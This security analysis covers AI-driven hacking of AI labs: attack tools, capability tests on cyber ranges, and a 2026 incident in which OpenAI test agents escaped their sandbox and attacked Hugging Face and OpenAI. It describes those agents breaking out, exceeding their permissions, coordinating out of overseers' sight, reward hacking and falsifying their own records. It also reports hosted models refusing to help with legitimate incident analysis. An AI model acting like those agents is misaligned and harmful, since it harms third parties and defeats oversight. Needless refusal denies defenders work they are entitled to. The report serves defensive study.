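Artex's developer eventually removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub, but other people's copies continued to spread. The security company Censys found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the owner of CyberStrikeAI, a similar tool, discontinued it after attackers abused it, but independent copies remained available.

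Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes Microsoft's reconstruction of an attack on an internet provider in which the intruder used CyberStrikeAI. The intruder was querying customer records within seven minutes of the first recovered command, and had put malicious files on three more servers within thirteen. When the network blocked direct outbound connections, the intruder set up another route through one of those servers. The provider contained the attack within a few hours. A security team that took an hour to respond to an alert would have been too late to protect the customer records.

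These tools also let small groups attack many organisations. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reports that one group used Artex to target more than 200 organisations in eleven days. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a single operator who ran twelve AI agents against organisations in eleven countries. By December 2026, US officials were linking hacks of the CIA and FBI to Chinese operatives using AI, according to PYMNTS's *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (2026).

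John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that autonomous attacks produce a lot of suspicious activity, but that criminals may only need to steal something valuable before defenders stop them. An AI lab may well detect such an attack while the intruder is still copying model weights, but the intruder could steal a short training recipe before anyone reads the first alert.

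### What a lab can see of its attackers

A lab that sells access to its models can see much more of an attack made with them than any one victim can. Anthropic had the operators' instructions, Claude's commands and the data that came back, so it could reconstruct GTG-1002's work across roughly thirty targets. It could also ban the accounts and warn organisations that might not have known they were under attack.

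In one case, this let Anthropic observe a criminal group whose stated goal was access to a pre-release Claude model. The group, GTG-50020, was Russian-speaking and had previously stolen data from hotel-booking platforms. It tricked an AI company's automated testing system into giving up its credentials, including API keys, which let software use a model and charge the use to the key's owner. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen routes to the Claude model, and all of them failed. Fenwick's security team had marked a similar attempt "unlikely" two years earlier.

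Stolen keys make this kind of monitoring harder, because the attacker's requests appear to come from the legitimate customer. Anthropic found a lone political hacker who had worked for a month using only other people's keys. Google has described attackers who get anonymous access to models through intermediaries and switch between automatically registered accounts.

An attacker who uses several models reveals only part of the operation to each provider. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) reports on an investigation by the security company CrowdStrike into four groups that attacked hospitals, governments and other targets. CrowdStrike could see which models the groups used because all four had left their servers open to the internet. Anthropic could have seen only the requests to Claude. If it had banned the groups, they could have continued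 with DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. The developer then has no record of the requests and no account to ban. Cyberoo's *LLM attack workflows* describes members of an underground forum discussing how to run uncensored models locally and combine several models in one attack. Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, but Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Sabin that they were "getting close to frontier-level capabilities".

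Provider controls may still keep attackers away from the strongest models. Anthropic's September report found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, which have extra safeguards, and all the cyber cases it describes involved weaker Claude models. But a lab can't conclude from a fall in abuse on its own service that fewer people are attacking with AI, because attackers may have moved to a model the lab can't observe. The study of 832 accounts has the same limitation, since it covers only Claude users.

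A lab's threat model should therefore assume that some attackers have capable agents that no provider will monitor or shut down. The lab has to detect these agents by what they do inside its network. If a lab like Fenwick sold no access to its models, it would have no customer logs to search and would depend entirely on its own alarms and on warnings from others.

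## Tests of how well AI systems break into networks

In controlled tests, researchers choose the target and count every failure, while investigators of real attacks see only the attackers who were caught and rarely know how many attempts failed. In May 2026, RAND reported that AI had given people little measurable help with hacking tasks. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened test network in all twelve of its runs, at a median cost of $168. Newer models and the switch from chatbots to agents explain much of the difference, but the tests also ran under very different conditions.

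### The same tasks, with chatbots and with agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, commissioned the RAND trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI helps non-expert attackers, an effect known as uplift. The 157 participants, who included both novices and people with technical skills, took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI. They had eight hours for three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that made up a complete attack. The challenges covered operating across a network, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

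On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The effects on completion were generally not statistically significant, meaning that chance could have produced them.

A trial of this size can detect only large effects. If 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and about 30% of them finished the easiest chain, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 20 percentage points either way. An 18-point gain would be hard to distinguish from no gain, so the trial does not settle whether AI substantially helped novices on the easiest chain. It is better evidence about the harder chains, where the chatbots of 2025 clearly did not make ordinary people capable attackers.

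AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people the basic skills or the motivation to get started. The models refused some requests from half of the participants who had AI, so the trial measured models with their safeguards on. Of those participants, 40% needed three or more follow-ups.

RAND then gave the same challenges to an AI agent, Claude Code, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). A person typed simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and otherwise stepped in only when a process hung. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

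The second study used newer models and ran them through Claude Code, which handles commands and error messages itself. A novice using a chatbot has to pass these back and forth and can make mistakes doing so. Because RAND changed both the models and how they were used, it is unclear from the two studies how much each change contributed. The trial measured how much AI improves a person's performance, while the second study tested whether the person's skill is needed at all.

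In at least one case, a model saved time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target. Sperisen and colleagues warn that real attackers' agents could likewise exploit what remains of an earlier break-in that the victim only partly cleaned up. Some of the low-cost results may therefore not have started from an untouched system. Even so, tasks that nearly everyone in the trial had failed could be done for $20 less than a year later, which is a very large change.

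The targets in these challenges had no active defenses. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that such tests were close to becoming too easy for agents, and that future ones should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI had been testing agents on longer attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network in which AISI planted an attack route. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version tested succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. The later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.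 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

The range has 32 steps, so even a small chance of error at each step greatly lowers the chance of finishing. An agent with one try per step and a 90% chance of success on each would finish only about 3% of the time. It would need about 96% per step to finish 30% of the time, and about 98% to finish 60% of the time. Real agents can retry, so they can reach the same completion rates with a lower success rate on each try. But a small gain in reliability, or in recovering from mistakes, can still double the number of completed attacks.

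AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing less than threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

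AISI intended its next major range, Zero Energy, to remain difficult for some time. It spent five months designing, building and securing the network with help from the security company SpecterOps, and did not plant a route through it for attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security architecture. The range represents a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists its main features as separate corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators' sensitive work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on the machines that automatically blocks suspicious activity.

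Each agent started on a computer connected to the network, with no login credentials and no internet access. The testers told it to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network and gave it no further guidance. They switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking.

Both of OpenAI's Astra models solved the range in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

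| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that it always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

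Besides applying known techniques, the Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability.

Attackers do not seem to be using AI in this way yet. A week before AISI published its results, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, but noted that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Anthropic had said much the same in September about the operations it had found. Attackers may not need original research while so many organisations leave known flaws unpatched, but a well-defended AI lab is one of the few targets that would require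 it.

Some coverage contrasted the five months AISI spent building the range with the five hours the fastest run took. Thesis9 points out that this compares building a network with breaking into one, so it doesn't show how AI attackers compare with human ones.

### What the range left out

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November. Its safeguards were off, so it behaved as it might for a thief who had stolen the weights and removed the refusals, not as it would for an ordinary customer. OpenAI later released the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk security work.

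A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no credentials, but AISI described their position as assumed compromise, meaning that an attacker already has a foothold. The 100% success rate therefore does not measure whether the models can get in from outside. AISI plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version of the range. The inside start is realistic for an AI lab because it resembles the position of someone who has taken over a contractor's laptop.

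Zero Energy's security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to the intrusion, so the agents had no need to hide. The range therefore provides no evidence about whether the models could have stayed hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by a security company, suggests that hiding may be a weak point. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on individual tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

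Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the model's 11 successes on Zero Energy, but Irregular and AISI may have defined "hardened" differently, and AISI's agents had the accidental head start. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on Irregular's individual network attack tasks but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which is another reason to be careful when comparing tests. High scores on short tasks do not reliably predict success in long attacks.

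How much a live security team would add depends heavily on the team. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes tests in which human attackers working for CISA gained extensive control of two real organisations' networks. Only one of the security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion.

The speed of an attack also matters, because defenders have less time to notice a faster one. If a security team had a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour, GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours would have about a 1% chance of finishing unnoticed. The chance would be about 20% for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours and about 57% for its fastest run. The 10% is invented, and a faster agent might be easier to notice. But if the hourly chance stays the same, a model that improves only in speed will still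 finish more of its attacks unnoticed.

Zero Energy also differs from an AI lab in its architecture. It is small, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. It runs entirely on the fictional company's own machines, while most organisations rely on cloud services. It has no real users and none of the old, neglected systems that build up in a working company. Its software lacked the latest updates, and AISI had to turn off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation.

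A lab's weights probably sit on large server clusters that run partly on software written by the lab's own engineers. An agent would have learned a great deal about Windows networks from its training data, but it would have to work out the lab's private systems as it went, which would probably slow it down. But fewer outsiders have looked for flaws in private software, and the Astra models' experiments show that they can investigate a system for which they have no ready-made attack.

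Finally, the agents only had to gain administrative control, not find the valuable files or move them out of the network. At a lab that followed RAND's advice to cap outgoing data, an intruder with administrative control would still have to get around the cap to steal a large model.

Some of these omissions may make the models look weaker than they are. AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and said that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve on them.

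### When attackers can run the model themselves

No provider can monitor the use of open-weight models, so attackers can use a new capability unobserved roughly when open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. The best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

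Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026. Epoch's estimate implied that an open-weight model would have similar abilities by October or November. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI then compared it with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new ranges with stronger defences than AISI's older ones. The two performed about equally well, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The lag between them was about five months, slightly shorter than Epoch's estimate.

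The same method gives a rough date of mid-May to mid-June 2027 for Zero Energy, six to seven months after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. The shortest lag in AISI's estimate, four months, would make it mid-March. GPT-6 Astra, which came out before GPT-6.2 Astra, also solved the range, so the date could be even earlier.

The date could also be later, because Epoch's index averages over many tests and open-weight models might take longer to catch up on the longest attacks. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range. But monitoring can fail even before any open-weight model catches up, since some attackers use stolen keys or buy access from illegal resellers.

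Developers can't recall weights once they have released them, and users can remove the safeguards. Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A lab that can use a frontier model on its own defences therefore has perhaps half a year to fix the flaws that model can find before attackers can search for them in private with an open-weight model.

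### A thousand attempts at $168 each

RAND's attacker classes have budget limits, which determine how many runs like those on Zero Energy each class could afford. A thousand runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total $168,000.

| Attacker class | Budget, up to | Runs at $168 each | Cost of 1,000 runs compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 (amateur) | $1,000 | 5 | 168 times the budget |
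| OC2 (lone professional) | $10,000 | 59 | 17 times the budget |
| OC3 (leading criminal group) | $1 million | About 6,000 | 17% |
| OC4 (many state-sponsored groups) | $10 million | About 60,000 | 1.7% |
| OC5 (top-priority state operation) | $1 billion | About 6 million | 0.02% |

If a thousand independent attempts each had a one in a thousand chance of success, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time. The thousand attempts would cost the criminal group in Fenwick's threat model about a sixth of an OC3 budget. Running them one after another would take about 21 months, but the group could finish in a week by running a hundred at a time.

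The comparison suggests that the cost of running models would no longer stop a criminal group from making many serious attempts. It does not prove that the group would get in, mainly because real attempts are not independent. Once a lab's security team notices the first few, it can close the route they share, and the remaining attempts may then have almost no chance of succeeding.

The price is also uncertain. AISI's $168 is the median for successful runs on a network where the agents had a head start. A failed run could cost more, because an agent may keep trying until its budget runs out. The total for a thousand runs depends on the average cost, which a few very long runs can push well above the median. The $168 also covers only model use, while RAND's budgets have to cover a whole operation. The group would still have to pay for people to choose targets and check results, and for computers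 that nobody can trace to it. It also could not simply buy GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off.

Some of these costs are likely to fall. GPT-6 Astra's median was $429, and the same attack cost about 60% less with the next model in the series. Attackers can already buy some expert work cheaply with open-weight models. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test of the period between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers already knew of the flaws, so these were not zero-days, but users who had not yet received the update were just as exposed. An OC1 amateur, who could not afford a zero-day in 2024, could just about afford one of these attacks.

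By RAND's figures, an OC3 group could buy as much expert work as an OC4 operation if each day of that work cost about $40. At that rate, GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 would pay for just over four days. If a human expert would need longer than that to break into Zero Energy from the same starting point, the model already cost less than $40 per day of expert work for this kind of task.

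## July 2026: OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face and OpenAI

The agents in AISI's tests stayed inside the networks AISI had built for them. In July 2026, agents in a different set of hacking tests, run by OpenAI, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the live computers that run its service. They also took over a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. Nobody had told them to attack either company. In a technical report released on 26 August, OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

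### The tests and the sandbox

OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar size, could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had trained the internal model to persist with hard tasks and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to see what the models could do without them.

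The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet. Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory could fetch software from the internet for the agents, and many of them used the same credential for it. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they could all write to the same store, and it had internet access.

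### Two months of warning signs

On 8 May, an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It attacked the package store to find a way out. The attack failed, but the agent left a file in the store. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file it needed left a note there asking other agents to upload it. From 13 May, more agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the store, partly by using information from the board. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access at about the same time.

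OpenAI began training the persistent research model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The model had access to the same store and could read what earlier agents had left in it.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of the store. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

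That was a serious but understandable mistake. A company running a hacking test expects to see hacking, so it may take an alert as a sign that the test is working. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

The activity continued for another week, until its volume took the store down late on 4 July. During the repair, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had administrator-level control. The staff took the store offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and reported the flaw to JFrog. On-call responders had found the message board on 27 June, but the people in charge of incident response still didn't know about it or understand why communication between agents mattered.

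OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. It had fixed the flaw but kept the shared service, and by the early hours of 8 July agents were on the internet again. That day they set up a new message board. On 9 July they used another previously unknown flaw to get past OpenAI's controls on outgoing traffic.

### From one server to several clusters

The agents first set up a base outside OpenAI. On 9 July, they took control of a security-testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put on the public internet. They did not breach Modal's own platform. They also used a leaked credential to enter someone's account at a storage service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1", and kept tools and stolen data there.

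Their attack on Hugging Face then went through the same five stages as an intrusion by people.

| Stage | What the agents did | When (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their tests, and found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset | 9–10 July |
| First access | Uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose its own credentials, and about eleven and a half hours later ran their own commands on a server | 11 July, 04:38 and 16:07 |
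| More privileges | Took full control of at least one production machine | Late on 11 July |
| Lateral movement | Gained administrator-level access to one cluster, started their own programs in others and joined the company's private network | 12 July |
| Exfiltration | Copied private benchmark files and four private code repositories | 12–13 July |

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on a single server to having administrator access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one system. They ran code on 41 production servers and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. They also proposed a change to the company's private source code, but it never reached the live software.

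Customers lost much less than this access would have allowed. Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reports that the agents opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark called CyberGym (quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that other companies download. With the same access, a different attacker might have tried to plant backdoors in those models.

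### How the agents pooled their discoveries

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

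Different agents carried out different parts of the attack. The agent that had started the board asked whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face, and another agent found some and posted them on 10 July. Early the next morning, the same agent worked out how to make a Hugging Face server disclose its secrets. A third agent repeated the method and posted instructions, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. Another agent was the first to run commands on a server. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board in this period, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack.

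A rough calculation shows how much sharing can help. Suppose a break-in takes five separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them. A single agent would make all five about once in ten billion tries. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them makes all five is about 1 in 14 million. But if the 700 agents share everything they find, only one of them has to make each discovery, and the chance of getting all five is (1 − 0.99^700)^5, or more than 99%.

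The 1% is invented, and real agents tend to get stuck in the same places, so sharing would help them less than in this example. Sharing still changes the estimate of what many cheap attempts can do. If a thousand attempts at $168 each start from nothing, most of the work in the failed ones is wasted. When agents share notes, a failed attempt can still give the next agent a password or a dead end to avoid.

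The agents also divided up the work. One of them, which the others knew by a name beginning PHASEONE, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Some recipients passed parts of their assignments on to others. Agents developed conventions for claiming a shared resource or asking others to hold off. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Coordination sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

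Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others. In one kind of experiment, an agent tried to crash the program it was supposed to attack so that other agents could learn what happened next. If the program did not recover, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. Another agent told one volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath".

Human intruders struggle to coordinate during lateral movement, as in the SolarWinds operation. OpenAI's agents coordinated themselves, with no person directing them. This probably matters more for a lab's threat model than any single flaw they found.

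The figures for agents and messages are more reliable than the account of what the agents were trying to do. There was far too much text for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, using about $400,000 worth of free access. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models under investigation, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They often caught it making errors, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified parts of the record of their own actions, although every case the investigators found was a small test. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it could remove non-public information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

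Wijk and colleagues also found that the attack had lost most of its force before Hugging Face ended it by locking out the remaining agents on 13 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment. The researchers think that some outside process killed these agents, but don't know what it was. It remains unknown how 700 agents would have fared against an active defender.

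### Why agents attacked a company to pass a test

The agents were trying to get a good score on ExploitGym, and many had tasks that they could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal evaluations. These were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the others. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. The benchmark was not meant to include impossible tasks, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable.

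Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. An agent with a very large budget had time to exhaust the legitimate approaches and look for others, while a small budget would run out first. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes "Difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation of the incident.

The accounts differ on what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. Hugging Face inferred from their commands that they came to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI also describes agents looking for answers online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had figured out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could already produce the right answers. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the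 scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained as intended. They hoped that records of other people's test runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show them how to get past that check.

OpenAI was not using such a check. Any of these agents could have submitted its flag and received a perfect score without attacking anybody.

Wijk and colleagues' explanation is more convincing because they had the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face had only the agents' commands. It also explains why agents that could already produce the answers kept going for days. The two motives would have looked much the same to Hugging Face, since in both cases the agents were after benchmark material and had little interest in other customers' files.

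OpenAI traces the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library it could not see. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it, and got its reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. In one of the training runs behind the research model, OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as training went on. Wijk and colleagues add that the agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought the results would help the group.

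In preliminary tests after the incident, the company also found that its usual product settings and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. This is some reassurance for customers, but a lab also has to test its models with the safeguards off, when it depends almost entirely on the sandbox to contain them.

Defenders would have struggled to predict any of this using threat models that begin with an attacker's identity and motive. Hugging Face had good reason to expect thieves and spies, but much less reason to expect AI agents trying to improve their score on another company's test.

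### How Hugging Face investigated, and why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts through its security records and picks out the few that deserve attention. A combination of these signals revealed the break-in. The agents had moved through the company's clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists improved alerts among its fixes, so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this had not happened reliably before.

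The company then had to work out what the intruders had done. It recovered about 17,600 actions, mostly from logs on the outside base the agents had used. At two minutes per action, one analyst would need almost 15 working weeks to review them. Most of the actions "went nowhere" (Fortune, 2026), but the investigators could not discard the failures. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that the thousands of failed paths hid the successful one.

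Hugging Face therefore gave the logs to its own AI agents, which reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. According to the company, this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with frontier models through their providers' commercial services, but the models refused. The analysis required submitting the attacker's actual commands and malicious code, which the providers' safety filters could not distinguish from a request to carry out an attack. Hugging Face then switched to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider.

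At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. It noted that no usage policy bound the attacker, while usage policies repeatedly obstructed the defenders. It later emerged that the attacking models belonged to a leading American provider, which had switched off the filters itself. Justin Sherman, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, remarked that an American model had attacked an American company, which then used a Chinese model to defend itself (Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

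Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Looser filters would also help attackers, and a provider that sees only text can't easily verify a user's claim to be investigating a break-in. Providers could approve security teams in advance, but that helps only organisations that apply before they need it. Hugging Face advised organisations to prepare for an incident by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run on their own machines.

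This is sound advice for an AI lab, which has the hardware, the staff, and usually its own model. A hospital or a small software company would find it harder to follow. For now, the models that defenders can count on not to refuse are open-weight models, which also allow attackers to escape monitoring.

Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before anyone knew who was behind it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Schneier asked why the United States was not charging OpenAI under its main computer crime law, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. The cases may differ in intent, since Morris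 released his program on purpose, while neither company's account suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face.

### The separate attack on OpenAI's research cluster

While some agents were attacking Hugging Face, others attacked OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI treats this as a separate attack because it contributed nothing to the break-in at Hugging Face. On 9 July, an agent began trying to replace a trusted test program in the package store with a version it controlled, which would have let it complete its task. It succeeded in replacing the program, but OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran the altered version. On 13 July, agents used another previously unknown flaw to take over the store again and steal the key the store used to sign administrator credentials.

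The most serious breach came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed its intrusion. Agents noticed that the machine hosting the store had a recently published flaw in its operating system, Linux. They adapted a public exploit for the flaw, took full control of the machine and moved on to others. In a separate run that day, agents using a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. RAND had warned that real attackers' agents could exploit such leftovers.

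The agents eventually controlled the whole cluster. They read 956 secrets (passwords, keys and tokens) from a service OpenAI used to store them, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents also created network connections that may have exposed part of the research system to the internet. OpenAI found no effect on customer data and did not mention any theft of model weights in its account.

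OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day. The agents were reading the secrets by 14:43, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. Most of the damage came after the alert. A response time of five and a half hours might have been tolerable against human intruders who had to stop and think. Three minutes before the shutdown began, one agent solved its assigned ExploitGym challenge in the intended way.

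At first, nobody at OpenAI connected the alert with Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had left in the account at Organization 1, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. Hugging Face's logs also contained the name of OpenAI's package store and the same account at Organization 1.

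OpenAI announced its role the next day. During the clean-up, it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model. It has since begun to rebuild its research security, starting with stricter isolation and closer monitoring of its agents.

It took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to discover where it came from. Hugging Face found the intrusion first, and OpenAI might have taken even longer if the agents had not left stolen credentials where its investigators could find them.

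### Have the fundamentals of security changed?

OpenAI called its agents' actions "a critical shift in the security landscape". It argued that defenders can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or will be limited by the attackers' attention and ability to coordinate. Agents can pursue many routes at once and combine weaknesses that look harmless on their own.

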